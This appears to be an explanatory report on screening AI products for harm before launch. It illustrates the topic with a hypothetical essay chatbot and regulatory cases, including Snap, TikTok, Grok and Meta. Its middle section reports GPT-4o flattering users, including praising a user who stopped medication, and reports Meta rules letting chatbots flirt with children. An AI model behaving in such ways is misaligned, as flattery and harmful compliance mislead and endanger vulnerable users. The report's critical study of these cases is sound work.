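Harms also differ in when a team can find out whether its own product causes them.

| Earliest point | What the team needs | Example from the essay chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The product's purpose, data and users | It stores children's writing |
| A working model | Tests with realistic inputs | Its feedback is harsher on second-language writers |
| Real use | Evidence of what people do with it over time | Pupils stop building their own arguments |

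At the idea stage, the team can confirm only that the chatbot stores children's writing.

### Harms that are visible in the plan

A plan already shows whether the product will collect sensitive data, serve children, or help decide who gets a job or a loan. Facebook's face recognition feature, for example, had to process people's faces to recognise them in photos, so its use of biometric data was clear without a prototype. A court approved a $650 million privacy settlement over the feature in Illinois, and Meta shut it down eight months later, in November 2021.

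When a company fails to prevent a harm, the screening form may not have asked about it, or the company may have decided to accept the risk. *Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li and Bickersteth, 2025) describes how OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. According to the New York Times, OpenAI knew that this was legally questionable but believed it was fair use. A better questionnaire would not have changed the decision, because OpenAI already knew about the problem and went ahead.

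Companies that build on another company's model can miss such a harm. A small company that built the essay chatbot on GPT-4 would find nothing about YouTube in its own plan, because another company had made that decision earlier. Problems with collecting and processing data contributed to 86 of the 499 generative AI incidents, so such harms are still common even though they are the easiest to catch early.

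### Harms that need a working model

Other harms depend on how well the model performs, which reviewers can't judge from a description. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which Google's image search showed 11 rows of male chief executives before the first female one, which was a Barbie doll. An image search described in a plan as returning relevant pictures sounds harmless. A single search for "CEO" on a working version would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to try it.

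Software that reads about similar products can't replace that test. *LITMUS* (2026) presents a tool that gathers evidence for and against a risk in a planned use of AI. One test case, a model that forecasts house prices, was based on Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business because its price predictions were inaccurate. The AI Incident Database recorded the risk that the model wasn't capable or robust enough, but the tool's evidence contradicted it. Published evidence can suggest that price forecasting generally works, but Zillow's own model performed poorly.

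Rare failures are hard to find even with a finished product. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to die once in every 100,000 conversations. A test with 1,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching it. If schools then used the chatbot for a million conversations a year, they should expect about ten such replies. An early screen can't estimate that rate and can only identify dangerous replies as something to test for.

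### Harms that appear only in use

Pre-launch testing can miss harms that arise when people rely on wrong answers. In Colorado, the lawyer Zachariah Crabill filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The court denied the motion, which also hurt his client. Testers could have measured how often ChatGPT invents cases, but the harm also depended on the lawyer not checking them. Testers usually know that the answers may be wrong, so they are poor stand-ins for a busy person who trusts the tool.

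Dependence that develops slowly is even harder to observe, because incident databases are built around single events. In the 499 incidents, the coders recorded over-reliance once and addiction once, but a loss of creativity or critical thinking 19 times. Li and colleagues suggest that such gradual harms may fall mainly on users. If so, the incident record understates the harm to the pupils the essay chatbot is meant to help. To detect this harm, a school would have to track pupils' unaided writing over months and, ideally, compare it with that of similar pupils who didn't have the chatbot.

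**Organised misuse.** Two men in China used a black-market app to turn photographs of faces into moving videos, then fed the videos into the tax authority's face recognition system in place of the phone's camera image. The system accepted them, and the men issued fake tax invoices in a fraud worth 500 million yuan, about $76 million. A screen might well have listed "someone fools the camera" as a risk, but this attack combined the system with an app that its designers didn't control. Red teaming might have caught the trick, though criminals can keep looking for such combinations for years after testing ends.

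Early assessment can miss harms that come from scale. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after a flood of poor AI-written stories. One such story does almost no damage, but if an editor spends ten minutes on each, a thousand take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Developers who test one answer at a time would see only acceptable short stories. The editors also weren't customers of the AI company, so their complaints might never have reached it.

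Some harms come from changes made after launch, which a check of the original plan can't catch. The Turkish news sites lost their readers when Google changed a search engine that had been running for decades. People searching still got results and might have noticed nothing wrong, so a test of user satisfaction could have missed the harm. Similarly, a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering to its users.

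Early screening can still help with harms that appear only once a product is in use. The essay chatbot's team can write down that pupils may become dependent on it, name someone to look for this, and collect a sample of unaided essays before launch. Without that baseline, a later decline in pupils' own writing would be very hard to prove.

### AI suggestions lean towards what tests can catch

AI tools that generate lists of harms may be weakest on harms that take longest to appear. In their workshops, Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people suggested were more systemic and long-term, while those from the AI mostly concerned the model's capabilities. They based this on their impression from reading the ideas and didn't count how many fell into each group.

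The AI's ideas were broad partly because the researchers had built the tool around six risk categories, including social and economic harm, so that it could suggest categories a team hadn't covered. They also limited each idea to 10–15 words, which is enough to say "invents quotations" but not to explain how helpful feedback could eventually leave pupils unable to argue a point. A newer model with a higher word limit might do better.

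If the pattern holds, AI suggestions help most with problems that later testing could catch anyway. The essay chatbot's team could use them to plan prototype tests, and spend its own meeting asking teachers what their pupils would do with the chatbot after a year.

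## What went wrong in products that were reviewed, or should have been?

A review can fail in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. OpenAI had already discussed the risk that ChatGPT would flatter people, so a longer questionnaire would not have helped. The social network X left a chatbot out of its published risk reports, and people later used that chatbot to undress others in photographs. A longer questionnaire might have helped in that case.

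| Product | Where the review failed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | A known risk had no launch test, and OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts | Withdrawn within days in April 2025 |
| Meta's chatbots | Reviewers approved rules that allowed harmful behaviour | Meta removed the rules in August 2025 |
| Snap's My AI | The UK regulator provisionally found the pre-launch assessment inadequate | Case closed in May 2024 after a fifth version |
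| TikTok Lite's rewards | The European Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before launch | Withdrawn from the EU; case closed in August 2024 |
| Grok's image editing on X | X's annual risk reports did not assess Grok | EU and UK investigations still open |

### OpenAI had discussed flattery but had no test for it

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT ran on at the time. By 27 April, the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. The chatbot replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

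That night OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company reviewed the update with four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
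|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| User trial | Ratings and usage from a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

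None of these checks measured sycophancy, so an update could not fail them for being sycophantic. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work hadn't yet become part of the launch process.

OpenAI could have run a simple test for sycophancy. The essay chatbot's team, for example, could submit the same weak essay twice, once without comment and once with a note in which the pupil calls it their best work ever. If the second copy gets much warmer feedback, the chatbot is flattering the pupil. OpenAI could also have used existing test questions for sycophancy, since Georgetown Law lists public collections of them.

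The user trial had a less obvious weakness, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to OpenAI's training signals. People often like to hear that they are right, so a flattering model could do well in both training and the trial. Pupils would probably also give more thumbs-up to a chatbot that called their essays brilliant. If a company used those ratings for both training and testing, it would not learn from them that the chatbot's feedback had become useless.

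OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them, and each looked beneficial. Its early explanation was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A company that screens one feature at a time can miss this kind of problem even if it asks good questions. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", and it normally reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product.

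Only the expert testers had doubts. OpenAI weighed them against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time, because a feeling that something is off is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI did not disclose how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they were uneasy about almost every release, most of their warnings were false alarms, and acting on all of them would have blocked almost everything. If they rarely complained, this warning deserved much more weight. OpenAI could also have delayed the release for a few days to work out what the testers had noticed.

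OpenAI then promised to treat made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

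There is little evidence on how well these changes work. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI published sycophancy test results for its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, so it had adopted some test by then, which should make the same mistake less likely. The promise to let a tester's doubts stop a release even when test results look good is probably harder to keep, and outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping it.

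### Meta's reviewers approved the harmful behaviour

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that defined what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It also let them produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji note that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

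The reviewers had considered children, since the document barred chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They may have focused so much on where to set that limit that they stopped asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a child at all. This is a guess, because their discussions are not public, but a child-protection specialist from outside the company would very likely have objected at once.

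Mistakes in approved rules are especially risky because later checks depend on those rules. Suppose the essay chatbot's rules required it to keep any family secret that a pupil reveals. If a pupil described abuse at home and the chatbot said nothing, a tester who compared its replies with the rules would mark it as correct. More testing would only confirm that the chatbot followed the rules. An automated review like Meta's would have the same problem if it used those rules as its standard.

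Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and said they were errors that contradicted its policies. Calling them errors doesn't explain how staff from several departments came to approve them. Later in August, the company said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or talk to them about self-harm, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use.

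Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite reports that some employees had earlier objected to giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic role-play, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, largely ignored them. So Meta had at least two chances to prevent the harm before journalists became involved.

### Snap finished its first assessment three days before launch

Snap first considered adding a generative AI feature to its messaging app, Snapchat, in January 2023. It had launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, by the end of February. Both dates are from the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. UK law required Snap to assess the risks to people's data before the launch.

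| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | First version of the assessment |
| 27 February 2023 | Launch to paying subscribers |
| 13 April 2023 | Second version |
| 19 April 2023 | Launch to all UK users |
| 19 May 2023 | Third version; the ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May 2023 | Fourth version |
| 6 October 2023 | The ICO provisionally finds that Snap broke the law |
| 22 November 2023 | Fifth version |
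| 21 May 2024 | The ICO accepts the fifth version and closes the case |

An assessment finished three days before launch is unlikely to change much in the product. Snap may have started thinking about the risks earlier, since it told the ICO that its detailed privacy reviews were in other internal documents. But the ICO provisionally concluded that the assessment had serious gaps because Snap hadn't properly considered how generative AI changed the data it handled, what could happen if it used the chatbot to target marketing at 13- to 17-year-olds, or whether users would understand what happened to their data. People may tell a chatbot about an illness or a break-up that they would never type into a search box, so an assessment written for an ordinary messaging feature would miss a lot.

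Teenagers were overrepresented among My AI's early users. Users aged 13 to 17 made up about 25.5% of Snapchat's paying UK subscribers who were active each day in March 2023, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users between 1 March and 18 April. Snap couldn't have known the second figure in February, but by the second version it had more than six weeks of usage data and was about to offer the chatbot to everyone.

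The first four versions also appeared to conclude that My AI posed a high risk to teenagers even after safeguards. Under UK law, a company that reaches this conclusion must consult the ICO before it starts using the data. Snap didn't, and later explained that it had recorded the conclusion by mistake. The ICO accepted this after Snap provided a signed witness statement. Still, the conclusion should have delayed the launch, and Snap left it in the assessment for almost nine months, correcting it only after the ICO's provisional finding. Probably no one with the power to stop the launch had read the document closely.

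The fifth version described the data in much more detail, examined the risks to teenagers separately and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them. That satisfied the ICO, which never ordered Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI, as it had threatened to do. It also made no final ruling on whether the earlier versions broke the law. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO's announcement closing the case, a senior official called the investigation a "warning shot for industry". Snap did not write this much better assessment until about nine months after the launch.

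### The EU duty to assess risk before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a stricter timetable for the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess certain "systemic" risks every year, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks before launching it.

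The platform makes the first decision about whether a feature is "critical", so this triage has the same weakness as any form that a product team fills in about its own work. If the platform decides that a feature is minor, the Commission may hear about it only when something goes wrong.

TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain in April 2024 with a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. On 22 April the Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had breached this duty by not properly assessing the risk of addiction, particularly among children, before the launch. It also threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok paused it two days later and in August made a legally binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

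The scheme's main risk was visible in the plan and unrelated to AI, since TikTok was going to pay people to spend more time on an app many already found hard to put down. The case ended without a finding that TikTok had broken the law, so the public never learned what its staff had considered. But the Commission got the feature withdrawn in less than four months, much faster than it has moved on Grok.

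### X's risk reports left out Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people could give Grok, X's built-in chatbot, a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress the person. Some of the pictures showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

This harm was much easier to foresee than a slow loss of writing skill. The plan for such a feature would show that anyone could upload a photograph of someone else, change it with a few words and post the result to a large audience. Apps built to undress people in photographs already existed. A tester with a working version could have checked for the problem in minutes.

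Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate service. X may have reviewed Grok internally without publishing the review.

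In January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it had sent the Commission a report before launching features with a critical impact (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Failing to do so would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Digital Services Act, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026.

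Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its own case two weeks before the Commission. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to update their risk assessments before making any significant change to their service (Ofcom, 2026). "Significant" is a lower bar than "critical", so the UK duty should cover more features. By 15 January, X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images, even when users said the people in them hadn't consented, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026).

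Besides reviewing documents, Ofcom announced, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, an audit of X and Grok for February and March 2026 in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices. This is a useful way to check a company's assessment because it can reveal features the company left out.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to illegal content. The investigation still covers whether X adequately assessed the risk of such content. Ofcom set aside the question of whether X adequately assessed the risks to children after X fixed a fault, unrelated to the reports about Grok, that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom had made no findings against X by then and planned another update before the end of the year.

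The UK law also has a large gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, although it was investigating the version on X. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. The essay chatbot would probably fall outside the Act for this reason, but it could come under the Act and need a risk assessment if the company let pupils share their feedback with each other. The ICO has opened its own investigation into Grok, which includes whether X and xAI, which provides Grok, had put suitable safeguards in place.

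Identifying a risk doesn't ensure that a company will address it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect people from scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged from one report to the next. The Commission also objected that Meta hadn't properly analysed how the scammers worked. These findings are provisional, and Meta can still contest them.

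### Successful catches rarely become public

All these cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often screening works. Suppose a company plans five products with serious problems. Its screening stops three, and the other two launch and make the news. Another company plans 32 such products, and its screening stops 30. Outsiders see two scandals at each company, although the first caught 60% of its problem products and the second about 94%.

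Ofcom reviewed the first risk assessments under the Online Safety Act across many companies, including those without a scandal, which gives a fuller picture than looking at scandals alone. WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* summarises the findings. Many companies hadn't named a senior person responsible for the process, and a substantial number of assessments were inconsistent or incomplete. Companies often gave little attention to risks from the design of the service, such as software that makes harmful posts more visible. The review couldn't show how many of the weak assessments led to harm.

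Companies have little reason to publicise the products they drop. Doing so could embarrass a client, help a competitor or raise questions about why anyone proposed the idea. One rejected project became public in 2021, when Reuters reported that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm the year before that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion, a review committee voted against the project because the system could repeat existing biases around race and gender.

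An early screen could do the same with a one-page plan, because discrimination in lending is well known and the system's purpose alone would trigger Microsoft's question about access to credit. But Google never built the system, so nobody can check whether it would have treated borrowers unfairly.

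## Do teams act on what a screen finds?

Suppose a screen flags that the essay chatbot may give harsher feedback to pupils who write in a second language. The finding helps those pupils only if someone on the team believes the problem applies to their product, understands which technical choice causes it, has the job of fixing it and has time to do so. If the fix isn't ready by the launch date, someone must also be able to delay the launch.

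Small losses at each of these five steps add up. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 33% of correct flags would lead to a fix (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A company whose screen caught 60% of serious problems would then fix about 20% of them. If the screen caught 80%, the company would fix 26%. If the screen still caught 60% but each later step succeeded 90% of the time, it would fix 35%. These rates are invented, but they show why a company may gain more by improving the later steps than by improving its questionnaire.

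*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. Awareness of ethical problems has grown since 2019, but more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give work on them lower priority than other AI development. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what hinders this work than of how often that happens.

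### People who think the problem isn't theirs

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing and interviewing staff at one technology organisation. RAI stands for responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety and similar concerns. A governance team there had prepared templates and training, and personally coached data scientists.

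The data scientists still treated the forms as paperwork. One skipped the fairness questions and filled in only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Asked by the researchers about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

The researchers suspect that news coverage contributes to this, because it mostly presents unfair AI as a matter of race and gender. An engineer on the essay chatbot could reason that the model never receives a pupil's race, and overlook that it does receive the grammar of pupils still learning English.

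To reach people like this, the researchers built a system that writes short, vivid stories about harms a person's own product could cause. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, recruited with adverts about evaluating machine learning in general so that the study wouldn't attract only people who already cared about ethics. Each person first assessed their own product against one fairness goal from Microsoft's template without any stories, then against a second goal with either vivid stories or plain ones of similar length.

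| Average per person | Plain group, no stories | Plain group, with stories | Vivid group, no stories | Vivid group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Types of harm (second task: new types only) | 1.23 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.38 |

With stories, the vivid group found about 4.5 times as many new types of harm as the plain group, but it had found fewer in the first task and so had more left to discover. Over both tasks, it found an average of 2.19 types, about 40% more than the plain group's 1.54. Some of the extra time was also spent reading, since people could request more stories. One participant spent 31 minutes working through five.

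The stories seemed to change some minds. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said the field posed little risk to society. After reading about software that works worse for code written by non-English speakers, the participant said, "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI [responsible AI]."

Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants and got nine replies. All six from the vivid group described changes, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or adding safety checks before training. None of the three from the plain group reported changing a product. This is encouraging, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified what they reported.

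The system also picked the most severe stories it had generated, regardless of how likely the harms were, so a persuasive story could lead a team to spend its time on a very unlikely one.

### Technical choices that never reach the reviewers

People who take a risk seriously also need to know what causes it. To save money, the essay chatbot's engineers might have it process only the first 800 words of each essay. A designer who had watched older pupils write would know that many put their best argument last, but might never hear about the limit.

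*AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined this handoff in hour-long design sessions with four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought that technical staff should draft the development plan because they know what is feasible. Five described inefficient communication between technical and other staff, and three said it was hard to turn technical specifications into choices that colleagues could evaluate. Their usual tools, such as the task tracker Jira, either had no space for discussing ethics or took too long to set up. Four thought extra meetings to explain the technology were infeasible and unnecessary.

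A sample of eight people is too small to show how common the problem is, but the larger review describes the same gap. Engineers often lack training in explaining test results, and specialists in law or ethics struggle to turn principles into instructions that engineers can follow. Without such instructions, a team may choose a fix that doesn't work. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. Deleting a pupil's first language from the chatbot's records wouldn't work either, because the pupil's sentences would still show signs of it.

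Wu and colleagues then built a tool in which engineers describe their plan in blocks, one for each stage of development. A colleague goes through the blocks with a checklist and reads AI-simulated reactions from people the product might affect. In a test, 18 practitioners found almost three times as many problematic design choices with the tool as with Google Docs and Microsoft's harms modelling framework. The test didn't cover whether engineers would change those choices.

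Designers may also arrive too late to question the product itself. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) note in *Making the Right Thing* that companies often bring designers in only after deciding what to build. When the researchers had practitioners compare several AI ideas, the practitioners were open to weighing ethical risks alongside commercial ones. Doing so is easier in an exercise than at work, where dropping an idea may mean that someone loses a project.

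### No owner and no time

A problem can also go unaddressed when responsibility is split between two teams. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) describes a large company where product teams check accessibility themselves, while a central team reviews responsible AI. AI output that stereotypes disabled people seems to be the central team's responsibility, but one employee noted that the safety part of a document used in its reviews had few examples involving disability, and another said that disability "was never a focus area".

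Fixing a problem takes staff and time, even when it has a clear owner. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams are often badly understaffed and must meet product teams' deadlines. Some practitioners had time only for superficial bias checks. Managers frequently object when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups find it even harder to set aside time and staff. If the essay chatbot's makers needed three weeks to compare feedback on first- and second-language essays, but their first school contract began in two, they would probably launch and promise to check later.

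Legal duties can make teams more likely to act on a screen's findings, because practitioners often win managers' support by pointing to regulation. By postponing its rules for high-risk AI, the EU may have weakened their case for now.

### Stanford made funding depend on the review

Grant applications usually give researchers little reason to mention possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to focus on benefits to the public. In 2020, Stanford University began requiring applicants for some of its AI grants to complete an Ethics and Society Review before receiving any money.

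Researchers write a statement, often about a page long, describing the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to other countries, and how the project's design will reduce those risks. The funder first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics then review each selected proposal, including one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and the panel can ask the researchers to respond.

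*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The panel sent back 16 of them (all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones) but eventually supported all 41.

One large project planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, which students the data would represent, and whether software rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present, testing with diverse groups and consulting experts on educational equity. Another team, developing a way to sense stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. This commitment is much weaker because an employer who buys the technology can ignore the papers.

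In a survey, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced their project's design. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects replied, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Interviews with 16 researchers produced a lower figure:

- Four could name something concrete they had changed, including one whose team was considering rebuilding its research around privacy.
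- Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to shape their work.
- Five saw no effect on the design.
- One might have made a change but had already collected the data.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. One team developing software to predict whether chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards, so the researchers consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists. They concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel for help. The institute doesn't say how many teams kept their promises.

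A company can't simply copy this arrangement. Stanford's panel stepped in before most of the work began, when plans were still easy to change, and its members didn't profit from the projects. A product gate, a check that a product must pass before launch, often comes after the company has spent money and promised customers a date, and the company pays for any delay its reviewers cause. But a university loses most of its influence once it has paid out a grant, and researchers can look for money elsewhere. A company can repeat its check before every release, and a product team can't take the product to another company. The closest equivalent would be to release a product's development budget only after the review.

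### When the form becomes the goal

Critics of screening worry that completing the form can replace thinking about the product. Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared their own work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. One Stanford researcher called the last round of replies to the panel "busy work" that wouldn't change the research.

A completed form can also help managers defend a decision they have already made. If a parent complained that the essay chatbot was unfair, the company could produce an assessment that listed the risk and a planned safeguard, even if nobody had built the safeguard. *Commitment Checklist* (2026) notes a similar problem at academic conferences, whose checklists encourage authors to promise things such as sharing code but don't ensure that they do it after acceptance.

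Defenders reply that even a dull form creates a record, has a named owner and gives people a reason to ask awkward questions. A Stanford engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because a panel would read the statement and the team didn't want to miss something obvious. Records can also help outsiders. The UK's data regulator could question Snap about the high risk to teenagers because Snap had written it down.

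Both examples depended on a reader from outside the team, and the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed shows that a form may achieve little without an outside reader who can insist on changes. The wording matters too. Stanford's applicants at first named risks and then argued that they were unlikely, so the university began requiring them to describe specific design choices that would reduce the risks. Under that requirement, the essay chatbot's team would have to replace "we take fairness seriously" with a commitment such as "we will compare feedback on 200 matched pairs of essays by 1 May".

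### Advice or a veto?

Companies can overrule advisers who are right, as OpenAI did with its expert testers. Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison, on real products, of reviewers who can only advise and reviewers who can block, but a study of AI research shows what can happen when reviewers lose their power.

Reviewers at ICLR, a major AI conference, can flag ethical concerns about a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that reappeared in public after the conference rejected them or their authors withdrew them.

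| Change after the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly changes to the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Changes to methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. New reviewers might not notice the omission, since usually only one of the three to five original reviewers had raised the concern.

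The 17% is only a rough measure of the flags' effect, because it leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag and may include changes they would have made anyway. Many authors had also finished their data collection and experiments by the time of the review, which probably explains some of the inaction. Still, the dropped concessions suggest that some authors were responding more to the reviewers' power than to their arguments.

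Giving reviewers a veto also has drawbacks. In the earlier example, seven of the ten flagged products were fine, and a veto on every flag would have held up all seven. Teams that fear a veto also have more reason to describe their product in reassuring terms. And reviewers can disagree about when to use a veto. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, but at least one member had wanted to veto several.

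Eleven of the 16 Stanford researchers interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them strongly preferred giving researchers a chance to revise first. Others, mostly engineers, worried that fear of possible harms would block important research. One medical researcher asked how much authority a panel should have if it faces no consequences for approving something harmful.

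Some reviewers have strong powers over a narrow set of risks. The boards that protect participants in US research can approve, reject or require changes to a study, but Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* explains that they consider only the study's effects on the people taking part. Such a board could stop a trial of the essay chatbot for mistreating the pupils in it, but not because the resulting product might harm other pupils later.

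The large company in the accessibility study expects products to meet minimum accessibility guidelines before launch, but senior leaders can grant exemptions, which are usually temporary. This compromise could work for other risks. The essay chatbot's makers could require the comparison of first- and second-language essays before launch unless the chief executive signs an exemption with an end date. A mistaken flag would then cause only a short delay, and if the company launched without the test, it would be clear who had accepted the risk.

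## Does early screening reduce later incidents?

Early screening prevents an incident only if the screen flags a problem, the team then changes or drops the product, and that change stops harm that would otherwise have happened. Some evidence supports the first two steps. In small controlled studies, people with harm-finding tools usually listed more possible harms, and some researchers changed their plans because of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Hardly any direct evidence shows whether screened AI products go on to cause fewer incidents. The most useful evidence comes from hospitals, which have used checklists and hazard analysis for years and keep much better records.

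### The comparison the claim needs

To find out whether screening reduces incidents, researchers would need two groups of similar products, one screened early and one not. They would count incidents in both groups the same way after launch.

Comparing screened products with unscreened ones can make screening look less effective than it is, because companies may screen the products they consider riskiest. Suppose a company screens the 100 products that worry it most and launches 100 simple ones without screening. If it screened none of them, 12 of the worrying products and 4 of the simple ones would cause incidents. Screening reduces the 12 to 8, but that is still twice as many as in the unscreened group.

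The same comparison can also make screening look more effective than it is. Companies that screen carefully probably also test more and respond faster to complaints. If they have fewer incidents, some of the difference may be due to that other work.

Comparisons can also mislead when companies count incidents differently. If the essay chatbot's screen lists over-reliance as a risk, the company may ask teachers to watch for it and hear of ten cases. A rival that never asked might hear of none and appear safer.

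### Most evaluations ask whether a tool is easy to use

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined how researchers evaluate tools for making AI development more responsible. In late 2022 they listed 243 possible tools, picked 27 of different kinds and analysed 37 publications about them. Only four of the 27 were mainly for choosing or designing a product, the stages where early screening happens, while nine were for testing.

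Most of the evaluations were small and tested whether people could use the tool. Nine publications reported on workshops, seven walked through a worked example, and seven used a survey after some other activity. In three, the tool's developers described their own experience of using it. Participants often came from the researchers' networks or companies, so they may have cared more about ethics than a typical product team.

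Berman and colleagues distinguish between usability, efficacy and effectiveness. A screening form for the essay chatbot is usable if the team can fill it in without trouble. It has efficacy if it works under ideal conditions, such as helping a team in a workshop spot that feedback may be harsher on second-language writers. It is effective if using it at work leads to fairer feedback. A form could easily be usable and have efficacy but still be ineffective because the team has no time to fix the problem.

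Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. One reported on a classroom exercise and another on a series of pilot workshops. None of the evaluation methods that Berman and colleagues counted compares incidents after launch.

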